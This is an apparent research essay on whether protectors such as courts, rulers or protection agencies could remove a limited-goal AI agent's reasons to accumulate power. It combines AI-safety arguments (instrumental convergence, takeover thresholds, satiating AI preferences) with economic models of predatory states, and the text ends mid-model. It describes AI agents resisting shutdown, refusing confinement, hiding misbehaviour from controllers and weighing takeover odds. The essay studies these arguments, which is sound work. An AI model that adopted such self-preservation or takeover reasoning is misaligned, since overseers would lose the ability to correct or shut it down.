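# External enforcers and property rights as a substitute for self-defense by AI agents with limited goals

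## Why an agent with limited goals may still want power, and what a protector changes

An AI agent has goals and acts in whatever way it believes will serve them. Since about 2008, several AI safety researchers have argued that capable agents will tend to gather resources and power whatever their goals, because power is useful for nearly everything. The usual example is an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and so has a use for all the matter it can reach. Even an agent with a modest goal may have reason to want power if stronger agents could take the little it needs. Resources it gathers for defense are just as unavailable to everyone else as resources used to make paperclips.

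One old answer is a third party strong enough to make private arms unnecessary. Thomas Hobbes argued for a sovereign on roughly this ground in the seventeenth century, and writers on AI have proposed modern versions, such as human courts that protect the property of AI agents, a state with automated police, or an AI system built to stop other agents from attacking one another. An *enforcer* is any third party strong enough to punish or prevent attacks on those it protects. Enforcers raise three separate questions that are easily confused, namely whether protection removes the agent's reason to accumulate, whether it keeps the agent safe, and whether the enforcer itself becomes the dominant expanding power.

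A *satiable agent* can reach its goal fully, or almost fully, with a limited amount of resources. An *expansionist agent* always gains from having more, or acts as if it did. Humans have both kinds of wants. A diver whose gear fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone keeps an ever-growing stockpile of oxygen canisters. Many people, however, would take vastly more wealth if it were easy to get. This comparison comes from *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Satiability doesn't depend on intelligence, since even a brilliant agent could want only for one car to be painted red.

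### From almost any goal to power

The classic statement of the argument is *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a set of "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His recurring example, which *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives in detail, is a robot that wants to win as many games of chess as possible. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that can foresee the unplugging has a reason to prevent it. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, and its chess goal gives it no reason not to. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. The same reasoning leads it to store its data redundantly, spread copies of itself across different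 places and protect itself against intrusion.

Researchers call this pattern *instrumental convergence*. Some subgoals are useful for so many final goals that one can predict an agent will pursue them without knowing its final goal.

These early arguments were informal. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model of an agent allocating resources across separate regions of its environment, but results about that environment may not apply to others. Tarsney (2025) gives a more general version in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) open to it, then works out which position an agent with a randomly generated goal would choose. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, the agent is more likely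 than not to choose the position with the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost surely choose that position.

Survival does well on this test because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could normally get that same lottery by doing nothing. Tarsney calls the case for resources "a bit more tenuous", since money, energy and computing power widen the set of available lotteries in every direction only if they help with every goal. He also reports that Gallow accepts some convergent subgoals but does not count power among them, and that Thorstad thinks the existing theorems give little support to fears of catastrophe. Tarsney proves that no general notion of power can rank all the options an agent might face. He argues that the prediction that agents will seek power holds up better for agents with a realistic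 chance of near-absolute power.

If the robot wants only ten wins, tutors and stolen computers soon stop being useful, because ten wins don't take much and an eleventh is worth nothing. The unplugging problem barely changes, since the robot still misses its goal if somebody switches it off after six games. In Tarsney's terms, extra resources give an agent more lotteries to choose from, but an agent that can already bring about its favorite outcome with near certainty gains little from them. Destruction still leaves it only one lottery, probably a bad one. So a limited goal weakens the reason to gather resources much more than it weakens the reason to stay in existence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the related point that an agent with a harmless goal is dangerous if it is competent enough to see that reaching the goal securely depends on removing a standing threat.

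A satiable agent among stronger ones may still want a lot of resources for backups, guards and weapons. *Defensive accumulation* means gathering resources beyond what the goal itself needs, to keep others from robbing, controlling or destroying the agent. It tends to escalate, because neighbors may feel they have to respond to whatever the agent builds. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, describes the standard model of an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off disarmed but neither wants to disarm while the other builds up.

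*If Anyone Builds It* argues, more pessimistically, that an AI will probably never be satisfied enough to leave others alone. If an AI has many preferences, a single insatiable one is enough to make the whole set insatiable. A goal that the AI can never be certain it has reached also gives it unlimited use for resources, since more of them can always raise its confidence a little. Even an AI that only wants one car to be red could keep building defenses to stop anyone from ever painting it blue.

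An enforcer can act against the vandal, but it can't change an insatiable preference or settle an agent's doubts about the paint. The argument from uncertainty best fits a superintelligence that can take the rest of the universe with almost no effort or risk, and it looks weaker for other agents. If each extra unit of resources takes effort or carries risk, an agent will at some point find that a little more confidence isn't worth it.

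### Cheap demands and believable promises

In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), the AI researcher Carl Shulman bases a proposal on limited goals. He considers AI systems that could plausibly threaten humanity but could not count on winning. He argues that whether such a system attacks depends on how the expected value of cooperating compares with the values of winning and losing a fight. To illustrate with invented numbers, if winning is worth 1 and losing 0, a system that gets 0.2 from cooperating does better by attacking whenever its chance of winning exceeds 20%. If it gets 0.95 from cooperating, that chance must exceed 95%.

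Shulman therefore makes two recommendations for a world in which nobody can build a robustly safe AI. Developers could build systems whose demands take few resources to meet. They could also treat the AI well, partly as a safety measure, by making a *credible commitment* to narrow the gap between what it gets from cooperation and what it would get from successful aggression. A commitment is credible when others can believe it because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it.

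Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, describe one possible design of this kind. A system could get almost its maximum reward just for continuing to receive an external signal, which humans could cut if they suspected misbehavior. It would then prefer to cooperate even if it were very sure of winning a fight. They also note a drawback: the system would have a reason to hide anything its controllers might take for misbehavior.

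They also discuss an AI that cares only about its own survival. Humans could promise not to threaten it if it agreed to confinement. The AI would accept only if it believed that humans would protect it against outside threats better than it could protect itself. Meeting that condition is much harder than supplying a reward signal. An AI that wants almost nothing may still refuse confinement because it doubts that humans would protect it well enough.

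Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies the idea to current AI development. Developers would give an AI nearly everything it wants that takes few resources to provide, as long as they do not catch it undermining their control. An AI with only such wants then has no reason to attempt a takeover unless its chance of success exceeds the degree to which developers satisfy it, multiplied by its confidence that they will keep their word. At 99% satisfaction, the threshold is about 79% if the AI's confidence is 80%, but about 30% if its confidence is 30%, even though its wants are the same. The AI may find it hard to be confident, because developers have so much influence over its beliefs that it can reasonably suspect them of having planted any given one.

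Redwood Research describes other ways that satisfying an AI's modest wants can fail. The AI may be confident of winning, or it may also have an ambitious want that it still acts on after the ones that are easy to satisfy have been met. It is also hard to find out what an AI wants. In two trials, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose a charity donation in one trial and declined to choose in the other.

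In these bargains, the humans who promise good treatment are also the party that the AI might attack, whereas a legal order adds a third party. Omohundro expects the chess robot to behave like a "paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess" if nobody counters its drives. He proposes that builders give autonomous systems cooperative goals and that society create a legal and enforcement structure for them like the one it has for humans, since laws and their enforcement usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm. His aim is to restrain dangerous agents, but a law against robbery also protects the robot from robbers, provided that it covers robots. Proposals to grant AI systems private law rights (to make enforceable contracts, hold property and sue for harm) rely on this protection.

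Sotala and Yampolskiy object that once AI systems hold great power, humans and narrow AI tools could not control the unsafe ones, so enforcement would require safe and very capable AIs. Anyone who can build those has already solved the hardest part of the problem, so Sotala and Yampolskiy would rather work on safe AI directly. They add that the approach assumes a gradual transition, since a small group of AIs that gained power quickly would face no enforcer.

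### Ten units and an attacker

Suppose an agent with no protector needs 10 units of resources for its goal and faces an attacker who spends 20 units on taking them. If the agent spends d units on defense, it keeps its holdings with probability d/(d + 20). (Economists call this kind of formula a contest success function.) Spending 20 gives the agent even odds, but 90% safety requires 180 and 99% requires 1,980. To be 90% safe, an agent with a use for 10 units must therefore gather 190, and anyone who saw only its behavior could easily take it for an expansionist.

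If an enforcer deters 95% of attacks and charges a fee of 1 unit, the agent can keep its holdings 95% of the time with no defense of its own, even if it loses to every attacker who isn't deterred. It spends 11 units in total. Without the enforcer, it would have to spend 380 units on defense to be equally safe.

The agent's motive to accumulate depends on how much one more unit of defense would improve its chance. Without the enforcer, the first unit raises that chance from zero to 1 in 21, a gain of 4.8 percentage points. With the enforcer, the unit helps only in the 5% of cases where an attack happens, so it adds 0.24 points. Because that is still a gain, an agent that could take resources without risk or effort would keep doing so. But suppose each unit it seizes carries a 1% chance of losing everything, for example because the owner fights back. The agent then does best to seize 36 units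 if it is alone and none if the enforcer protects it.

If the enforcer, which has a strength of 200, turns on its client one time in ten, an unarmed client keeps its holdings only when the enforcer both stays loyal and deters the attacker. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, which is worse than the 90% the agent could have reached alone, though it takes 1 unit instead of 180. With 180 units, the agent would have only a 47% chance in a fight against the enforcer, and it would need 1,800 for a 90% chance. The first unit of defense now adds 0.26 percentage points to the agent's overall chance of keeping its holdings, hardly more than it did under a loyal enforcer, while seizing that unit would add about 0.86 points of risk. So the agent stays unarmed, with a 14.5% chance of ruin.

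An overwhelming enforcer can remove an agent's reason to accumulate power by making resistance futile, even though the agent may still be in serious danger. The enforcer's strength alone can determine whether the agent arms itself. Suppose an enforcer turns on the agent it protects one time in five. The unarmed agent is 76% safe whether the enforcer's strength is 200 or 20. It doesn't arm against the stronger enforcer, but against the weaker one the first unit of defense adds 1.1 percentage points of safety, so the agent starts seizing again.

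| Arrangement | Chance that an unarmed agent keeps its holdings | Gain from the first unit of defense (percentage points) | Units worth seizing at a 1% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 0% | 4.8 | 36 |
| Loyal enforcer | 95% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Strength 200, turns on client 1 time in 10 | 85.5% | 0.26 | 0 |
| Strength 200, turns on client 1 time in 5 | 76% | 0.29 | 0 |
| Strength 20, turns on client 1 time in 5 | 76% | 1.1 | 4 |
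| Loyal enforcer with a 30% chance of disappearing | 66.5% | 1.6 | 9 |

A peaceful client is therefore poor evidence of a trustworthy protector.

All of this assumes that a unit of defense offsets a unit of attack, which is the assumption most worth questioning. If each unit of defense counted for ten, 90% safety would take 18 units and the agent would need a protector much less. Omohundro (2009), in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, gives a reason to think that defense might take few resources. Intelligent entities in conflict would each make themselves so complex that rivals waste resources on sensing and modeling them. If posing hard problems is much easier than solving them (he assumes the conjecture that P ≠ NP), some weaker entities could survive alongside stronger ones. An agent could also try to deter attacks. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, credits Shulman with the idea that an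 agent could rewrite its own goals to value retribution, even when retaliating harms the agent itself, and then show the new goals to its rivals. This makes the threat believable, though the agent still needs the means to retaliate.

### Four conditions on a protector

The example suggests four conditions that any protector has to meet, be it a court, a king or an AI system.

The enforcer has to be effective. If it deters only half of all attacks, the first unit of private defense is worth 2.4 points, ten times as much as when it deters 95%.

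The protection has to cover the AI agent itself. Courts that protect the property of humans and companies do not protect an agent that cannot own property or sue. Such an agent is in the position shown in the first row of the table, or possibly a worse one, because the same courts may punish it for arming itself.

The agent also has to expect the protection to last. Defenses take time to build, so an agent that expects to lose its protection has to start building them early. If there is a 30% chance that a loyal enforcer disappears before the attack, the agent does best to seize 9 units while the enforcer is still there. A protector that has kept every promise can still fail to prevent this if the agent doubts the protector will last.

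The enforcer must also not be a threat to the agent. This condition is the hardest to check from outside. When protection is weak, excludes the agent or looks temporary, the agent has a reason to arm itself, which others may notice. A strong enforcer, however, can prey on its client without provoking that reaction. The condition also conflicts with the need for effective protection, because an enforcer strong enough to deter every attacker is also too strong for its clients to resist.

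## A ruler who taxes producers and guards them

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes described the satiable agent's problem as it arises among humans. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it "farther than their security requires". Others would be content to live "within modest bounds", but they cannot survive for long by defense alone while the conquerors gain power, so they have to expand too, which Hobbes thinks they have a right to do. They can safely stop only when some common power is strong enough to keep everyone in awe.

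In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that it is useless to grant a monarch power on conditions. If the monarch and his subjects disagree about whether he has met them, no judge can settle the dispute and they are back to fighting. Covenants are only "words, and breath" unless a public sword backs them, and the monarch holds the sword. A sovereign can therefore make his subjects' promises to each other credible, but he has no similar way to back his own promises to them.

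The same worry appears in a much older text, the First Book of Samuel, where the people of Israel ask the prophet Samuel for a king to judge them and fight their battles. In the translation published by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, Samuel warns them that a king will take their sons for his chariots, their best fields and vineyards for his servants, and a tithe of their crops, but they still want one. Some of what the king would take is needed for protection, since the sons in the chariots are the army that the people asked for. The rest is *tribute*, which is whatever an enforcer takes from those it protects beyond what protecting them requires.

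### Producers, predators and a king

Grossman (2002), in *Make us a king*, a paper he first circulated in 1997, works out when they would have been right. In his model everyone starts with X units of resources and chooses to be a producer or a predator. Producers divide their resources between making things and guarding them, while predators make nothing and live off the producers. Let R be the number of predators per producer, and let G be the amount a producer spends on guarding for each unit he spends on production. A producer keeps this fraction of his output:

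p = 1/(1 + θR/G)

The number θ (theta) measures how good predators are at taking things. A producer chooses G to maximize his consumption, pX/(1 + G), treating the number of predators as given, which gives G = √(θR). Predators share what they take equally, so the ratio of a predator's income to a producer's is θ/G. People change occupation until the two incomes are equal, which happens when G = θ and R = θ. Everyone then consumes X/(1 + θ)².

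With θ = 1, half the population preys on the other half. A producer spends half his resources on guarding, loses half of what he makes with the rest, and keeps 0.25X.

Much of this waste is avoidable. If every producer guarded slightly more than θ, predation would yield less than production and all the predators would give it up. But one producer's guarding has almost no effect on the number of predators, so no producer guards more in order to reduce it. A state that can tax everyone can impose the extra guarding. If it acted purely for the producers, it would set G just above θ and leave each of them with X/(1 + θ), or 0.5X in the example.

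Grossman's king has other aims. He wants to maximize the consumption of a ruling elite, so he takes a fraction t of each producer's resources, spends some of it on guarding and gives the elite the rest. He can't tax predators, which means that a producer who finds the tax too heavy can turn to predation, and in the model nothing else limits the king. To keep everyone producing, he needs:

G(1 + G)(1 − t) = θ

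(Strictly, the left side has to be slightly above θ.) The king always chooses to deter all predation, because a producer who turns to predation stops paying taxes. The elite does best when G = θ + √(θ(1 + θ)), and each producer then consumes θX/(G(1 + G)).

At θ = 1 this king takes 88% of a producer's resources, about 71% for guarding and 17% for the elite. The producer keeps 0.12X, less than half of what he had in anarchy. His loss comes from the spending on guards, since the elite takes only 0.17X from each producer, while predators used to take 0.25X. Heavy taxes make predation tempting, and the king has to spend far more on guards to make it unattractive again.

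Grossman's equations give the following results for other values of θ, with all amounts as fractions of X.

| θ | Share who prey in anarchy | Producer's consumption in anarchy | Under a state run for producers | Under the self-interested king | Elite's consumption per producer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 3.02 | 75% | 0.062 | 0.25 | 0.062 | 0.071 |
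| 4 | 80% | 0.040 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.008 | 0.091 | 0.023 | 0.024 |

Producers are better off with the king once θ passes the value at which √(θ(1 + θ)) equals (1 + √(θ/(1 + θ)))², which is about 3.02. Grossman presents this result as a vindication of the biblical request for a king: if predation is effective enough, even a selfish king is better for everyone, including would-be predators. The vindication seems weak, because the king helps producers only if at least three quarters of the population would be predators under anarchy, and at θ = 4 he improves a producer's lot only from 4% of his resources to 5%. Where predation is ineffective, a king leaves his subjects much worse off, because they have no good alternative with which to threaten him.

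Grossman notes that the model leaves out several things that would help producers, who might evade taxes, work less or depose the elite. It also leaves out war between states, which would hurt producers. Israel also wanted a king to fight its battles. In the case of war, Grossman thinks each society does best to form a state whatever its neighbors do, since stateless societies tend to end up ruled by others. If states did nothing but fight, however, the average citizen would be worse off than in a world without states.

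Tribute of this kind can also give a satiable agent a new reason to accumulate. Grossman doesn't discuss such agents, but his equations scale with X, so we can calculate how much an agent needs to hold to end up with 10 units for its goal. At θ = 1 it needs 20 units under a state run for producers, 40 in anarchy and 82 under the king, even though the king has removed every robber.

### Rulers who leave their subjects no better off

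Rulers do more harm in other models of the same situation. In *A Model of a Predatory State*, Moselle and Polak (1997) find that rulers who extort taxes for their own ends can push both output and popular welfare below their levels under both anarchy and organized banditry. The state's ability to provide protection or irrigation can leave people worse off once taxes have adjusted, even though providing them may make the state look like the product of a social contract. In the version published in 2001, Moselle and Polak add that such a state chooses the public goods that raise its revenue, which aren't necessarily the ones that raise welfare. They also find that a state and a mafia can benefit each other even when they don't collude, so an enforcer may not want the threat to its clients to go away.

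*Proprietary Public Finance* (Skaperdas 2011) starts from an anarchy that happens to match Grossman's at θ = 1. A producer who spends a fraction x of his time on self-protection makes 1 − x units and keeps a fraction x of them. He does best with x = 1/2, which leaves him 1/4 of a unit. Out of 100 people, 50 are bandits, and total output is 25 units.

Now a single ruler hires guards at the going wage of 1/4. G guards protecting P producers save a further share √(G/P) of output from the bandits. The ruler does best to hire 20 guards, just enough to end banditry. The other 80 people produce 40 units in total, of which they keep 20, the guards get 5 and the ruler gets 15. The whole gain over anarchy goes to the ruler, and everyone else still has 1/4.

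The producers still spend half their time on self-protection, although there are no bandits left. They now defend themselves against the ruler, who has the guards and can take whatever his subjects can't physically keep from him. Skaperdas contrasts this with hiring a modern security firm such as Brinks. Customers don't fear extortion by Brinks, because they can sue it and a state will enforce the judgment. Under anarchy, the protector is also the one who enforces contracts, so a contract with it offers little protection.

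Producers are worse off if the ruler is better at extraction than the bandits were. Suppose that self-protection of x now saves only x² of a producer's output from the ruler. Producers respond by raising x to two thirds, and each keeps 4/27 of a unit (about 0.15). This makes them 41% poorer, while the ruler's income rises by only about 1%, from 15 to 15.2. Skaperdas points out that the ruler still wouldn't want to commit to the lower tax.

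A ruler so strong that resistance is futile can leave his subjects with no reason to arm. Here, however, a stronger ruler makes them defend themselves more, because doubling x quadruples the share they keep. The effect of a ruler's strength depends on how much more his subjects can keep by adding to their defenses. For example, buying a sword may be pointless against a king's army, but burying grain can still keep some of it from him.

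The models disagree mostly because they limit the ruler in different ways. Grossman's producers can't hide anything from the king or resist him, but they can quit and become predators, and this threat limits him more when predation is more effective. In Skaperdas's model, a subject's income depends on what he can withhold by his own efforts. A ruler who is exactly as good at taking as the bandits leaves him the same amount they did, however much the guards have raised output. According to Grossman, Moselle and Polak treat the state's power to inflict harm as fixed. Producers gain only if this power is neither so small that the state is useless nor too large. Their model also leaves out the state's ability to take into account how guarding deters people from becoming predators, which is the advantage that drives Grossman's result.

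I would not put much weight on any one number from this literature. In *The economics of violence in natural states*, van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel (2016) find that minor changes in their model's parameters greatly change how much elites take and how well everyone else lives. Bad outcomes may also be common. *Anarchy and Development* argues that the poorest countries face a choice between predatory government and none, and that their citizens may do better with none.

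In all of these models, a subject's protection comes from the harm or trouble he could still cause. An AI agent that could hide its resources, move elsewhere or turn to robbery would have some influence over the tribute an enforcer charges, but one that runs on hardware the enforcer controls may have none. Even a well-protected agent therefore has a reason to keep some ability to cause trouble, though protection was supposed to make that ability unnecessary.

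### The bandit who stays

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) gives the best-known argument for preferring a selfish ruler to none. In the 1920s the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily and used his army to suppress bandits, including a large roving band led by a man known as White Wolf. Most people in the territory apparently much preferred Feng to the roving bandits. This puzzled Olson at first, because roving bandits leave, while Feng stayed and kept taxing.

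Olson's explanation is that a bandit who settles down and monopolizes theft gains an interest in his victims' output. A roving bandit takes everything, so people produce little. A *stationary bandit* takes a regular share and leaves enough to make work and saving worthwhile, which brings him more over time. He also pays for things that raise output. If he receives a third of any increase in national income, he will spend on roads or police until the last dollar raises that income by only three dollars. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf preying on elk. His interest in their output has a limit, since he will keep raising taxes until a further increase would reduce his revenue.

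A ruler's restraint also depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose he could seize an orchard and sell it for 100, or tax it at 10 a year. He gains more from taxing it if he expects to rule for thirty years, but more from seizing it if he expects to be gone in five, in which case he becomes a roving bandit again. Such a seizure is *expropriation*, the taking of property without the owner's consent, by force or by changing the rules. A far-sighted ruler would like to promise never to do this, but no court can hold him to it, because an autocrat is by definition someone no judge can overrule. Olson thinks this is why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life, and why they often favored dynasties even though a king's son was unlikely to be the best person to rule. Olson knows of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected their subjects' property.

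Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of this argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximizer, and points to Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. *When is a State Predatory?* (1999) argues that a secure, far-sighted regime may be more predatory, because economic development tends to upset the distribution of political power, and rulers who care about the future have more reason to block it.

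### Why a ruler might accept a court

Hobbes and Olson both assume that nobody can hold an absolute ruler to his word. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, agrees and argues that this is a serious problem for the ruler himself. He needs supporters to win power, and they take risks in return for later rewards. Once he has won, he is tempted to withhold those rewards, and supporters who expect this won't fight for him.

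In Myerson's model, a ruler collects revenue from an island and must defeat challengers who arrive at random. If the ruler has n captains and the challenger has m, the ruler wins with probability nˢ/(nˢ + mˢ), where s measures how much an advantage in numbers counts. In his worked example, s is 1.5, revenue is 90 per year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, fighting a battle costs a captain 5, and the discount rate is 5% a year. The contest settles at 30 captains on each side, and each captain needs an income of 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile. The ruler therefore pays his captains 75 of his 90, or 83%.

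If the ruler keeps his word to his captains after a victory, he gets 15 a year and has even odds of surviving each challenge, which is worth 100 to him in present value. If he cheats them, and the worst they can do is stay at home when the next challenger arrives, he keeps the full 90 a year until that day, which is worth 360. He would therefore cheat, so nobody joins him. But if the captains meet in a court, and a complaint from any one of them leads to his immediate overthrow, cheating is worth nothing to him. He then pays them, so creating a court that can depose him allows him to raise an army.

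Myerson also calculates that a leader who deals with each captain separately can't credibly raise any force once his rivals have more than about 12 captains. The limit rises to about 16 if the captains can communicate with each other but can't depose him, and to about 38 if there is a court that can remove him.

The court works through a *focal point*, an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to. No captain would desert alone over someone else's unpaid wages, but each will desert if he expects the rest to do the same. A tyrant can try to destroy that expectation. In Myerson's reading, Ivan the Terrible and Stalin did this by spreading enough suspicion to stop their courtiers from coordinating against them. He regards such cases as exceptions, since supporters who foresaw them would not have helped the tyrant gain power.

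The model is much less comforting for everyone outside the court. The island's revenue comes from peasants who meet in pairs at ripe fields and, without a ruler, would risk a fight over who harvests the crop. The ruler decides who may claim each field, and a secure ruler can charge the claimant up to the crop's full value. This can leave the peasants with nothing, which is also their average payoff without a ruler if each decides at random whether to fight. Myerson says that cheating people whom the courtiers regard as alien may not damage the ruler's reputation at court, so such people have no protected claims on him.

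AI agents could easily be in that position. A government might treat its officials, soldiers and voters scrupulously, and they might still not be alarmed if it seized an AI's property. The protection can extend to others, because members of a ruler's court can take any broken rule as a sign that they are next. Myerson traces English common law partly to Henry II's need, around 1160, to assure former supporters of both sides in a civil war that he would treat them equally. Rulers later extended such rights to more of the population. Military competition often led states to extend political rights, because they needed the loyalty of larger armies. A ruler who no longer needed his subjects would not face that pressure.

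Ma and Rubin (2017), in *The Paradox of Power*, describe another way for an absolute ruler to make his promises believable. Taxes in Qing China were low by Western European standards, and Ma and Rubin suggest that a ruler who can't credibly promise not to confiscate may gain from keeping his administration too weak to confiscate effectively. An enforcer could copy this by limiting its own ability to find or seize its clients' resources, but it would probably also become worse at finding their attackers.

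### A ruler with limited wants

The rulers in these models all want as much as they can get, so any conclusion about a ruler whose wants can be satisfied is an inference from the models.

In Grossman's model, producers do much better under a moderately greedy king than under one who takes as much as he can. At θ = 1, the king can extract at most 0.17X per producer, which leaves each producer with 0.12X, compared with 0.25X in anarchy. A king who wanted only 0.05X could deter all predation and leave each producer with 0.42X. A king could take up to 0.14X, about four fifths of the maximum, before producers would be better off without him. Taking the last fifth harms producers a great deal because, near the maximum, each additional bit of tribute requires a lot of extra tax and guarding. But the king must also care a little about avoiding waste. If he cared only about his own income, he would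 have no reason to prefer leaving producers with 0.42X to collecting the same 0.05X with so much guarding that they were left with almost nothing.

Myerson's model gives this idea less support, because its ruler has rivals. Suppose he wants almost nothing for himself except to stay on the throne, and his challengers still bring 30 captains each. He would spend nearly all of his 90 on captains, which would buy him about 48 of them and a 67% chance of winning each battle. He could improve those odds with any further revenue he could extract from the island. To his subjects, he would look just like an expansionist. Hobbes's argument about people who would be content "within modest bounds" also applies to the sovereign if others want his throne. This fits the historical pattern that Olson describes, in which palaces and shoe collections cost societies far less than their rulers' appetite for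 military power, prestige and territory.

A satiable ruler therefore helps most when his position is secure, but even then his subjects may have trouble recognizing that he is satiable. In a model of *political predation*, citizens watch a government that has so far left their property alone. They can't tell whether it is benevolent or is waiting for the economy to grow before seizing their property, since a predatory government also has reason to behave well until then. They become more optimistic with each year of restraint, but their remaining doubt still slows growth and adds a risk premium to wages. An agent with modest wants could face the same doubt under a secure ruler with modest wants, and keep some defenses that it would never need.

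## Protection firms that grow into states

Grossman, Olson and Myerson all begin with someone who already rules or is fighting to rule. An agent that needs protection might prefer to hire a firm, as a shop hires security guards, and switch to another if the service is bad or the fee too high. Competition would then restrain the protector without any court above it. This works only if the agent can still switch firms, and if firms win clients by charging less rather than by fighting each other.

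### How one agency comes to dominate

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, gives the best-known account of a state that grows out of private protection. He tried to answer anarchists who hold that every state violates somebody's rights by describing one that could arise without violating any. People start in a state of nature, where all may defend their own rights and punish anyone who infringes them. They tend to overrate the wrongs they suffer and punish too harshly, so feuds continue, and the weak can't punish the strong. Neighbors first promise to defend each other, but everyone is then always on call, and a quarrelsome member can involve the rest in his fights. Entrepreneurs therefore start selling protection through agencies that investigate complaints before acting on them.

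Sooner or later, two protection agencies take opposite sides in a dispute. If one of them always wins the fights that follow, the loser's clients switch to it. If each wins close to its own headquarters, clients move or switch agencies until each agency has its own territory. If the two are evenly matched, they agree to accept the rulings of a common court to avoid more fighting. In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system, which Nozick calls the dominant protective association.

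He thinks this market tends toward monopoly because the value of protection is relative. Second-best protection is worth little against clients of the best agency, whereas a second-best car still gets its owner to work. It also loses value each time another customer leaves for the best agency. He illustrates why people join with invented payoffs for two neighbors. If one belongs to the dominant agency and the other stays out, the member gets 10 and the outsider gets 0. If both join agencies and each tries to stop the other from joining, they get 5 each. If neither joins, each gets x. As long as x is below 10, joining is better whatever the neighbor does. But if x is 7, both would be better off had nobody joined, and the state is the result of a prisoner's dilemma rather than the solution to one. A satiable agent could join such an agency for the same defensive reason that would otherwise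 lead it to buy weapons.

### From dominance to legitimacy

A dominant agency seems to fall short of being a state in two ways. First, it has no *monopoly on force*, because independents still enforce their own rights. A body has this monopoly when it alone may use force in a territory and can enforce that rule. Second, the agency protects only those who pay.

Nozick closes the first gap by arguing that people may defend themselves against unreliable or unfair methods of punishment, and that an agency may do this for its clients. Everyone has this right, but only the dominant agency can exercise it against everyone else. It therefore ends up judging everyone's methods, including its own, and it alone can "act solely by its own lights".

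Once the agency forbids independents to punish its clients, the independents can no longer deter those clients from harming them. Nozick argues that the agency owes them compensation, and the cheapest form is protection against the clients. The agency may charge an independent for this, up to what self-defense would have cost him. It doesn't owe him protection from other independents. Nozick concedes that the people running the agency might fail to provide this compensation, but he assumes that people will generally do what morality requires. That assumption is a weak guarantee for an AI agent, since an agency that doesn't think AI systems have rights could disarm them and see no reason to compensate them.

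The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* objects that the argument depends on an unusually weak idea of rights. Independents and rival agencies have a right to carry on with their own methods, yet the dominant agency may override that right if it compensates them enough. Later in the book, Nozick treats owning something as having the right to decide what happens to it, and doesn't suggest that others may take it if they pay. The weaker idea would also permit more than he wants, because a state could tax people without their consent as long as it gave them protection of equal value, whereas his minimal state has to fund itself through fees.

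Nozick has another argument, which doesn't rely on compensation. He holds that it is wrong to punish someone without good evidence of his guilt, even if he is guilty, and that an agency may therefore forbid such punishment. According to the encyclopedia, however, an act can be morally defective without others being entitled to stop it by force. They would be entitled to if the act violated a right to a reliable procedure, but Nozick set out to show that people have such a right, so he can't assume it.

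These objections seem strong to me, though they don't count against the prediction that one agency will dominate. An agent deciding whether to disarm has more reason to worry about what would hold the dominant agency to its duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that competition no longer would, because an area with enough competition to keep fees down has too much for any one agency to count as a state. Nozick describes no constitution to take competition's place, and the client can no longer fire the firm it hired. The client would do better if evenly matched agencies shared a court but remained separate businesses, because it could still switch between them. Some of Nozick's critics think his account of a common court leads only to this kind of federation, and that such a federation isn't a state.

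Nozick places one limit on the agency: it may not stop people from joining or strengthening a rival, because gaining strength leads to wrong only if someone later decides to misuse it. A country may strike first at an enemy who has started the countdown on a device with a 20% chance of conquering it, but not at a neighbor merely because the neighbor is growing stronger and has a 20% chance of attacking within ten years. The same rule would forbid enforcers from stopping an agent that stockpiles weapons for its own defense. However, the agency restrained by this rule is also the only body strong enough to uphold it.

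### Lords who fight over producers

Unlike Nozick, Konrad and Skaperdas (2006) assume in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* that clients can't leave a bad protection agency. They think this assumption fits most of history better. From ancient Mesopotamia to feudal Europe, peasants had few alternatives to working the land where they lived, and rulers fought over who would tax them. When clients can't leave, a protector gains more by taking territory than by lowering his price.

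The model starts from a state of anarchy in which half the people are bandits and everyone has an income of 0.25. Skaperdas used this starting point again in his 2011 paper.

Producers can do better by guarding together. If the members of a group give an average fraction z of their time to common defense, each gets as much protection as f(z) of private guarding would provide, where f(z) is larger than z. A producer who also spends xᵢ of his time on private guarding and contributes zᵢ to the group has an income of:

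U = p(xᵢ + f(z))(1 − xᵢ − zᵢ)

The function p gives the share of output that a member keeps. In the main example, p(x) = x and f(z) = √z. If all the members gave a quarter of their time to the group and an eighth to private guarding, each would have an income of 0.39, the highest they could all reach.

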